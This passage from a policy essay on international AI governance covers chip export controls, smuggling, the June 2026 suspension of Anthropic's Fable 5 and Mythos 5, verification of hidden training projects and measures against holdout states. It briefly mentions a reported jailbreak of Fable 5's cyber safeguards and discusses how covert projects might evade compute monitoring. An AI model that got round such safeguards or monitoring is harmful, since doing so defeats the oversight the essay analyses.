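Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States began using them against Chinese AI in October 2022, when it barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia then made slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The first controls evidently left Chinese developers enough computing power to come close to the state of the art.

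Policy then went back and forth, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned another slowed-down chip, the H20. In July it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much better H200, with the government taking 25 percent, though it still withheld Nvidia's newest generations. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the rules for these sales, issued in January 2026, require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and to have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Plan A's critics call similar checks dystopian, but almost no one noticed when these were introduced.

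The closest thing so far to a worldwide chip regime was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none, and most of the rest faced a default limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years. The rule also placed export controls on certain model weights. Industry and several American partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

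Even if fully enforced, the limits would have been loose for a non-proliferation agreement. A country with 50,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than ten months (347 million chip-hours ÷ 50,000 ÷ 24 = 289 days). The United States gave up the limits because American companies wanted the sales and other governments resented their place in the ranking, and both groups would also object to a two-tier deal.

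The November 2026 rule deals with the rental problem that the UN board had identified. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had until then advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the four South-east Asian countries, with exceptions for some buyers.

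The threshold for rentals is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would take more than 50 years to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. The rule is therefore aimed at frontier training, and a Chinese company could exceed a cap as low as MIRI's without renting enough chips to reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so it's too early to tell whether the rule works.

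### How many chips leak

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The best-known case since then involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia equipment for data centres in South-east Asia. According to Business Today, a Chinese company linked to Megaspeed allegedly helped move perhaps 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China.

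Nobody has proved this in court. The Commerce Department has investigated possible smuggling, and Singapore's police opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in February 2025 that is still open. Megaspeed maintains that it is a legitimate business, according to the Tehran Times article *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*. The account also mixes smuggling with renting, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without the chips ever entering China.

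If the figure of 240,000 smuggled chips is roughly right, that is more than enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But buyers acquired these chips over several years, and a developer would need to gather most of them in one place. Chips scattered among dozens of companies are much less useful for frontier training, though they work well for running models.

Small numbers of controlled chips are easy to get. Business Today reports that in October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close links to the Chinese military and is on the American export blacklist, bought two H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000. The high price suggests that the controls make chips more expensive, but it isn't high enough to deter a government.

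This is a poor record compared with that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Libya never got a working enrichment plant out of the parts it bought from A. Q. Khan's network, whereas chip smugglers deliver finished products that are ready to use. Still, the United States was trying to keep chips from China, which has a large technology industry and extensive legitimate trade, while selling the same chips to China's neighbours. Most potential holdouts would have fewer ways around an embargo, especially if China also enforced it.

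### Chips that China makes itself

Beijing, like Washington, now limits the flow of Nvidia chips into China. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tehran Times. An H200 matches an H100 in raw speed and has more memory, so these chips could complete nearly four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, but the companies still want Nvidia's chips and software, which suggests the domestic ones aren't yet as good.

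Manufacturing is the main reason. At the end of 2025 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was still making AI processors with a method comparable to one TSMC introduced in 2018. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Memory is another bottleneck, because the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

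Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype lithography machine that generated extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to turn its first EUV prototype into machines that factories could rely on, though it had no finished machine to study.

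China can make chips in quantity without EUV. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, each with roughly four-fifths of an H100's rated speed. If Huawei met the plan, its output for the year would equal about 470,000 H100s, which is a lot for a holdout but only a fraction of what Nvidia sells in a quarter.

### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

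In June 2026 the American government briefly controlled AI models instead of chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

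Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available to a smaller group of customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasoning, arguing that the technique found only minor software flaws and that other publicly available models could find them too.

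The restriction didn't last long. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners for a time after talks with officials.

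It isn't clear that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries but applied it to every foreigner. A customer who types a question receives an answer, not the weights. The department could reply that a developer with access can make something like a copy through distillation, by asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The article considers this a stretch, since regulators have previously held that potential access to a technology isn't the same as releasing it. The Diffusion Rule would have created a proper legal category for model weights, but the government had stopped enforcing the rule, and it deleted the category in November.

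As a technical matter, the order worked better than any chip control. Within hours, nobody outside Anthropic could use the models, whereas four years of chip controls have not kept Nvidia's products out of China. But the order worked only because the weights were on the company's own servers, and a government could not have cut off an open-weight model this way.

The episode also showed other countries the risk of depending on a leader's models. Axios reported that allies who had been using Mythos 5 to strengthen their computer security lost access without warning. After June 2026, followers in a two-tier deal would have good reason to demand a guarantee that the leaders can't withdraw access, or to demand their own chips, which would make the deal harder to enforce.

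### Whom chip controls could stop

Acting together, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could control nearly all of the supply of new AI chips to most other countries. The likely holdouts among those other countries can't make advanced chips and couldn't build the industry to do so in a few years. They would have only the chips they already had, in most cases far too few to build AI systems that match the most advanced ones.

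Chip controls are useful for limiting frontier training but nearly useless for enforcing a low threshold. An embargo could plausibly prevent a country from gathering 100,000 chips, but not the 500 needed to perform 10^24 FLOP in about two months, since many countries already have that many. The MIRI draft would therefore depend on registration and inspection to enforce its cap, and on chip controls mainly to keep violators from far exceeding it.

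The five governments have much less power over China. They can slow its progress, and the gap between Huawei's planned output and Nvidia's sales suggests that they have. But China already has enough domestic and imported chips to train models close to the frontier, and each restriction gives it another reason to make its own chips.

Chinese chip exports would weaken control over every other country. A holdout willing to take a year could train a model the size of Grok 4 with about 40,000 H100s, or 50,000 Ascend 910Cs if they ran as efficiently. Those 50,000 Ascends would be a twelfth of Huawei's planned output for 2026. For now, Chinese companies probably want every chip Huawei can make, so few will be left for export. If production grew beyond what they needed, China could supply several holdouts without much sacrifice, and an American embargo would mainly send customers to Huawei.

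A second supplier wouldn't necessarily end the cartel, however. The Soviet Union could have sold nuclear technology to countries that the United States refused, but it took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the beginning because it didn't want more nuclear powers either. China might similarly decide that it doesn't want other countries to build superintelligence, especially if the agreement bound China too. Chip controls could then help the two governments enforce limits they both wanted, but the United States couldn't rely on the controls for long to enforce limits that China opposed.

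## Could a secret training project be found in time?

Even if the United States and China both wanted to limit AI, each would suspect the other of cheating. Chip controls can't settle that suspicion, because both countries already own millions of chips. Inspectors would have to check what members did in their declared data centres and also search for hidden ones, since a government could follow every rule at its declared sites and cheat elsewhere.

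Iraq also hid nuclear work from inspectors in the 1980s. It belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while it worked on enrichment in undeclared places, including buildings at the research centre they were visiting. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement that gives its staff some access to undeclared places, but each country can choose whether to sign it.

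### How small a hidden site could be

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 operations at which the draft's ban begins. (The earlier figure of two years assumes that the chips always run at full speed.) A thousand H100s would take 29 days.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 (5×10^26 FLOP) | Approximate power |
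|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 16 kilowatts |
| 100 | 10 months | 400 years | 100 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 10 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 100 megawatts |

The longer inspectors take to find a site, the smaller the sites they must be able to find. If they need a year, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP means finding any site with more than about 80 H100s (10^24 FLOP ÷ 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip ÷ 31.6 million seconds in a year). That many chips fill ten servers, which fit in one room and use about as much electricity as 70 American homes. If the limit were the size of Grok 4's training run, inspectors would only have to find sites with more than about 40,000 H100s, and a site that large uses as much electricity as a town.

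A secret project might also split its training across several hidden sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that training spread over distant data centres will lose little efficiency. If so, inspectors have to worry about small sites as well as large ones.

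Members could miss a small site at first and still act in time if they found it later, because a model just over the MIRI draft's limit would be far from superintelligence. That margin shrinks as training methods improve.

### Looking for undeclared chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Only a handful of factories make the chips, while any building with enough power can be a data centre. Inspectors would use owners' declarations and on-site counts to locate all the chips on one date, then make sure that none went missing. They would also monitor the factories so that every new chip was counted.

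| Method | What it can show | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | How many chips a country should have | Yes, if companies open their books |
| Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Where large data centres are | Yes |
| Visits and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Informants, interviews and spying | What a secret site is for | Yes, but with unpredictable results |
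| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each new chip is | No, they need better protection against tampering |
| Records of chip use, partly re-run by inspectors | What declared chips were doing | No, this needs years of development |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train a large model together | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment |

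Outside estimates of a country's chips are far too rough to reveal a secret training project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates, one from adding up every known source of chips and the other from the needs of China's AI models. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100s, but each calculation was very uncertain. Even a 10 percent error would be 280,000 chips, seven times as many as a year-long training run the size of Grok 4's would need. Inspectors would therefore need the manufacturers' own records. But those records show only the first buyer, and the estimates of smuggling into China suggest that well over 100,000 chips can be diverted to other buyers in a year.

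Satellites can find the largest sites. A 100-megawatt data centre needs heavy power lines or its own generators, and its cooling equipment gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. A one-megawatt site is much harder to pick out, because large hospitals and small factories use as much power. Satellite images of a building's cooling equipment also don't show whether the computers inside are training a model or processing bank payments.

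Public information is also limited. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters. It included 43 percent of Meta's but none of Apple's, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Intelligence agencies should do better, because they have better satellites and can intercept communications. But a government running a secret project would try to hide it, whereas these companies mostly weren't trying to hide their computing power from Epoch.

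Informants may reveal a secret project that machines fail to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying them, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a government is more dangerous than exposing a bank, so the paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

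The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that informants can reveal a lot, but that it may take years. Western governments learned the true scale of Biopreparat only when one of its directors defected in 1989, about 15 years after it began. An AI project would need far fewer staff than Biopreparat. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, according to the same paper, and an intelligence agency could notice if several dozen of the best stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

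A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, perhaps because governments fear a retaliatory demand or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Members of an AI agreement would probably have the same fears.

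### Checking the data centres that members declare

Inspectors can start by checking whether a data centre has enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000. If the operator can account for 91 percent of the chip-hours, too few remain for the run. With 100,000 chips, the operator would have to account for just over 99 percent. Scher and Thiergart admit that this is hard to do reliably against a government determined to cheat, partly because it's hard to tell from a chip's power use what the chip is working on.

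*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check the operator's account without reading everything. Devices on the cables between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes of all the data that passed. A hash is a short string of digits computed from the data. Changing even one letter of the data gives a different hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to put the matching data into a secure computer, which would repeat the work and report whether the operator had described it truthfully.

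Random checks can work even if inspectors check only a small share of tasks. Suppose they re-run one task in a thousand and a forbidden training run would take 10,000 tasks. The chance that they miss every one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the run needed only 1,000 tasks, they would miss it 37 percent of the time. These figures assume that a forbidden task always fails the check, which engineers still have to prove.

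Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors have an advantage because a cheater has to avoid detection every time. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. This is reassuring when the gain is modest, but a government that thought a secret superintelligence would let it dominate the world might accept a very high chance of being caught. To deter that government, the checks would have to be close to certain to detect cheating.

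A cruder method is to limit how fast data can move. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a customer's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could hardly train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the operator's code. The method will weaken if researchers find ways to train with less communication between chips.

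Estimates differ on how soon any of this could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centres compute aren't verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten says the technology Plan A relies on would take one or two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount, location and use of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, written for a workshop on AI verification, some chips can already prove that nobody has tampered with the code they are running. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such chips are secure enough against a government with the best hackers in the world.

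The slower estimate looks more realistic, because so few people are working on the problem. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a 2026 workshop of about 40 people who had mostly agreed on what a basic system should do but had not yet published the design. Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent.

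If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could send inspectors, who can already count chips, watch the doors and question the staff. Scher and Thiergart think human access can often substitute for missing technology, so even an agreement signed soon could be verifiable if governments wanted it badly enough.

### The chips Plan A would miss

Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox's interview puts the share of AI computing power in data centres large enough to declare at about 99 percent. If 1.5 percent of China's 2.8 million H100s went untracked, those 42,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours and match Grok 4's training run in about 11 months.

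Plan A treats this as a smaller risk than MIRI would. It expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to build a superintelligence, by which time the deal should have served its purpose. The main reason is that progress depends heavily on computing power. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else devotes to research. It also couldn't easily buy more chips, because inspectors would be watching the factories.

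The authors also expect detection to improve. They hope that by 2040 better lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres will make governments very confident that no covert project exists. Their hope for lie detectors seems optimistic, because scientists don't yet consider them reliable for screening people.

The weak point in this argument is that Plan A makes companies publish their research methods. A covert project could read all of them and, in the scenario, would start only about a year away from superintelligence. The plan is meant to limit this help by having legal projects progress more through larger training runs than through better methods, because a small project can copy a method but not a data centre. Whether this would work depends on how far good methods can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody knows. *Additional research for Plan A* describes substantial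 remaining uncertainty about covert projects.

The same hidden cluster would matter more under the MIRI draft, because everyone else would stop advancing under its fixed cap and even a slow secret project would eventually get ahead. In Plan A, the declared projects keep advancing for several years, so a small secret project falls behind.

### What else inspectors would see

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, has a large data centre in Utah. China could hardly be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model there unless its inspectors, or someone it trusted, went inside. The American government would have strong reasons to keep them out, as China would with its own military computers. Companies also have secrets to protect, and American companies already accuse China of stealing theirs.

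An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also reveal its weaknesses to its enemies. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Nuclear inspectors face less of this problem because a civil reactor contains few military secrets, whereas a data centre may hold the secrets of everyone who uses it.

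In the 1980s, inspectors saw too little of Iraq to discover its nuclear programme. After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers to search the country, and they destroyed many weapons. But Iraq kept obstructing them, particularly at presidential palaces and sites used by the security services, and ended cooperation in 1998. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein told his interrogators that he had feared letting Iran see how weak Iraq was. The inspectors had asked to see so much that Iraq refused them even though it had little left to hide.

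Spying would remain a risk even with inspectors from neutral countries, who might seem more acceptable than Chinese officials in Utah. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the UN, but American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used their mission to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch each other. This would make spying harder but wouldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they see.

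Technical checks could reduce what an inspector needs to see. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and the secure computer releases only an answer in a format that both sides have agreed on in advance. Several devices of different origin repeat each calculation and compare results, so neither government has to trust the other's chips. People would still have to guard the equipment and inspect the wiring. They would also learn how many chips a site had, which a military might consider secret.

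Such a system will produce false alarms, because a faulty chip or a software error could look like cheating. Someone who did cheat could also claim that a faulty chip was to blame. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons in 2003 as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed, with more disclosure at each stage until they can tell an accident from a violation.

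Auditors could also work inside the AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes similar full-time auditors for the leading developers. They would see far more than a device on a cable could record. They would also see more trade secrets, although Plan A would remove much of that problem by requiring companies to publish their methods.

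Commercial data centres therefore look possible to inspect, at some cost, but those run by armies and intelligence agencies are harder. If governments set the limit on training compute near today's frontier, they could exempt a few military sites, because a site with 10,000 H100s would need four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The MIRI draft's limit is much lower, and the same site could exceed it in three days.

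### Research that needs only a few chips

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would be much harder to check than its limits on training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper from June 2026, cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP of computing. Eight H100s can do that much in less than four days, and the MIRI draft would leave twice as many unmonitored. The paper calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

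However, AI developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint at larger scale, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs. Someone doing forbidden research would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which ideas work at scale, and inspectors would be more likely to notice a bigger cluster.

The paper lists 28 possible measures, most of which concern people and organisations more than chips. Leading developers could register their research plans, let an AI system screen their code for forbidden work, and have several employees regularly sign statements that no such work was under way. Inspectors could interview researchers and, with a warrant from an international judge, search their computers. Some measures would be oppressive, and the paper says a few may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

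Most researchers would probably stop if frontier AI research became a crime, because companies would no longer fund it and few people would want to risk prison for an idea they couldn't publish. The paper estimates that total effort on this research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but describes the figure as speculative. A government running a secret programme could still pay its researchers and protect them from prosecution, so the threat of prison would do little to stop it.

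AI systems may soon do much of this research. That would make a secret programme harder to find, because it would need fewer human experts who might reveal it. It would also make some monitoring easier to accept, since reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's email. But inspectors could only monitor the AI systems they knew about.

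## What could members do about governments that refuse to join?

A government that stays outside an agreement has no duty under it to accept inspections or limit the AI it trains. Members would have to give that government reasons to join or take away its means of building dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think a coalition that included the United States and China could get nearly all other states to join, with economic sanctions for some of the reluctant ones. Their draft agreement also provides for attacks on any state that still tries to build superintelligence.

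### What members could offer

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. A member could also run existing models under supervision without fearing that other members would attack its data centres. Some governments would call this second benefit extortion, because members would be offering protection from their own attacks.

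The offer is good for a country that couldn't have trained a frontier model anyway, and members could easily afford to improve it. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at October's price costs about $24 million. Giving that much supervised computing power to each of 100 poorer countries would cost $2.4 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Nvidia's annual sales at the mid-2026 rate. Approved models cost almost nothing to copy. Members could add a share of AI companies' revenue, as Plan A suggests, though they would have to agree on a formula.

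A holdout might doubt that the access would last, particularly after American allies lost access to Mythos 5 without warning in June 2026. To address a similar worry about reactor fuel, the IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can get fuel there, so it has less reason to enrich its own. A neutral country could hold approved models and the chips to run them for the same purpose. But the fuel bank didn't lead Iran to give up enrichment, and a reserve of approved models wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted better models than the agreement allowed.

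Inducements can also persuade a hostile government to pause. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, and North Korea froze its plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. By then the reactors were years behind schedule. Eight years might be long enough for Plan A, but not for a halt that has to last decades.

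Some governments would want AI mainly for defence, and members could offer to protect them instead. The record of such promises is mixed. The presence of American troops makes the US guarantee to defend South Korea fairly believable. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. Any government offered protection in return for giving up AI will know about both cases.

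### Rules about use as well as spread

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe NPT+, an arrangement that combines limits on who has a technology with norms about how its owners may use it. They consider it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies. Their definition doesn't include sharing benefits, but they point out that the nuclear regime also spread the benefits of nuclear energy, so an AI version could combine limits, norms and shared benefits.

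Norms of use could matter a great deal to a holdout because they restrict the countries that keep the technology. The five recognised nuclear powers have each said, with various reservations, that they won't use nuclear weapons against NPT members that don't have them. The leaders of an AI agreement could similarly promise not to use AI to attack members' power grids or banks. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with a similar pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

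Such a promise would be hard to check. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, and a government could hardly show such weapons to inspectors without making the weapons useless. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. They think it's too soon to say whether NPT+, intrusive inspection or a single international AI project would be most feasible.

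### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. Every country in the United Nations has since joined. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-members, or import refrigerators and certain other goods containing CFCs from them. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt.

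An example with invented numbers shows how these rules could lead every country to join. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 20 and that losing all its trade in CFCs and goods containing them costs it 100. A country that stays out loses this trade with members, while a country that joins loses it with nonmembers.

| Members' share of world trade | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
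| 40% | 20 + 60 = 80 | 40 |
| 60% | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 20 + 20 = 40 | 80 |
| 95% | 20 + 5 = 25 | 95 |

Once members have more than 60 percent of the trade, joining is cheaper than staying out. Each new member then makes staying out more expensive for the rest, and no member gains by leaving. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing because countries keep to it out of self-interest. Below 60 percent, staying out is cheaper under the same rules. The protocol's drafters guarded against too small a start by requiring at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption to ratify it before it took effect.

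South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members agreed to a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Barrett, an economist, gives the trade rules much of the credit for the protocol's success. The fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes for CFCs surely helped too, and the effects of the three are hard to separate.

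### Could a chip embargo do the same?

A chip embargo would start from a stronger position in one respect. If the five governments that dominate the chip supply all joined, governments that stayed out would have trouble buying chips from the first day. The MIRI draft would restrict other advanced processors as well as AI chips. Members could sell these processors to outsiders only with the approval of the agreement's technical body, and the draft defines "advanced" as any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

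But outsiders could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would be watching, or use members' models over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off both kinds of access as a further step. Keeping them available at first seems sensible, since a holdout with supervised access to AI has less need to build its own and more to lose.

If China stayed out and sold chips to other holdouts, the world might settle into two trading blocs. An embargo would then be self-enforcing inside each bloc, but it would not stop the race between the blocs.

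Members' own companies would also be less enthusiastic about a chip embargo than they were about the ozone rules. Banning imports from non-members protected a manufacturer that had given up CFCs from foreign competitors that hadn't. A chip embargo takes customers away from Nvidia and gives it nothing in return, so members would have to enforce the embargo against companies that wanted to sell.

For civilian AI, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose something closer to the Montreal rules. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to export AI hardware to uncertified countries and would restrict imports of goods made with those countries' AI. A country might have to adopt both rules to be certified, so that it couldn't profit from trading with outsiders while enjoying the benefits of membership.

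The import rule would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but inspecting a shirt won't show whether its manufacturer used AI to plan production. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same problem with goods, such as circuit boards, that non-members made using CFCs but that didn't contain any when finished. They considered banning these imports but concluded in 1993 that a ban wasn't feasible. Members of an AI agreement would probably do better to restrict AI services sold over the internet, where the product is plainly AI.

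A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators because other chemicals could replace them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Older AI models would be a substitute for newer ones for many civilian purposes, but not for a government that wanted a military lead over its rivals. A trade rule that worked on a country selling refrigerators might therefore have little effect on that government.

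### Sanctions

Sanctions would hurt a company more than a government. A company trains models to sell them, so losing foreign customers, banks and suppliers could ruin it. A secret military project has no customers to lose, and a determined government can protect it from shortages by diverting supplies from the rest of the country.

Technology sanctions can badly hurt a company, but Huawei's case shows that the damage may not last. In 2020 American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, and its revenue fell by 29 percent the next year. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China, and by 2024 its revenue had nearly recovered. But Huawei had a large home market and a government willing to support it. A company in a small country would have neither on that scale, so members could expect it to recover much more slowly, if at all.

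The MIRI draft lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps that members should normally try before using force. Visa bans could matter more than usual because few people can do frontier research, and many of them would hesitate to join a project that prevented them from ever working or studying in most of the world.

### What the MIRI draft says about force

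The draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. They could sabotage its work through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or bomb its data centres. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change the government. The attacker must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The executive council would then review the action.

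Each member also promises not to treat a measured attack of this kind as a provocation and not to retaliate. This could prevent a war between members, for instance if China bombed a data centre in a country friendly to the United States. But the promise doesn't bind an attacked country that never joined, because a treaty binds only states that have consented to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Most international lawyers doubt that this covers an attack on a project that might become dangerous later.

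Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. They admit that these precedents show only that governments can take such actions, not that the actions work. Stuxnet destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within about a year. The 2025 strikes did far more damage, but inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

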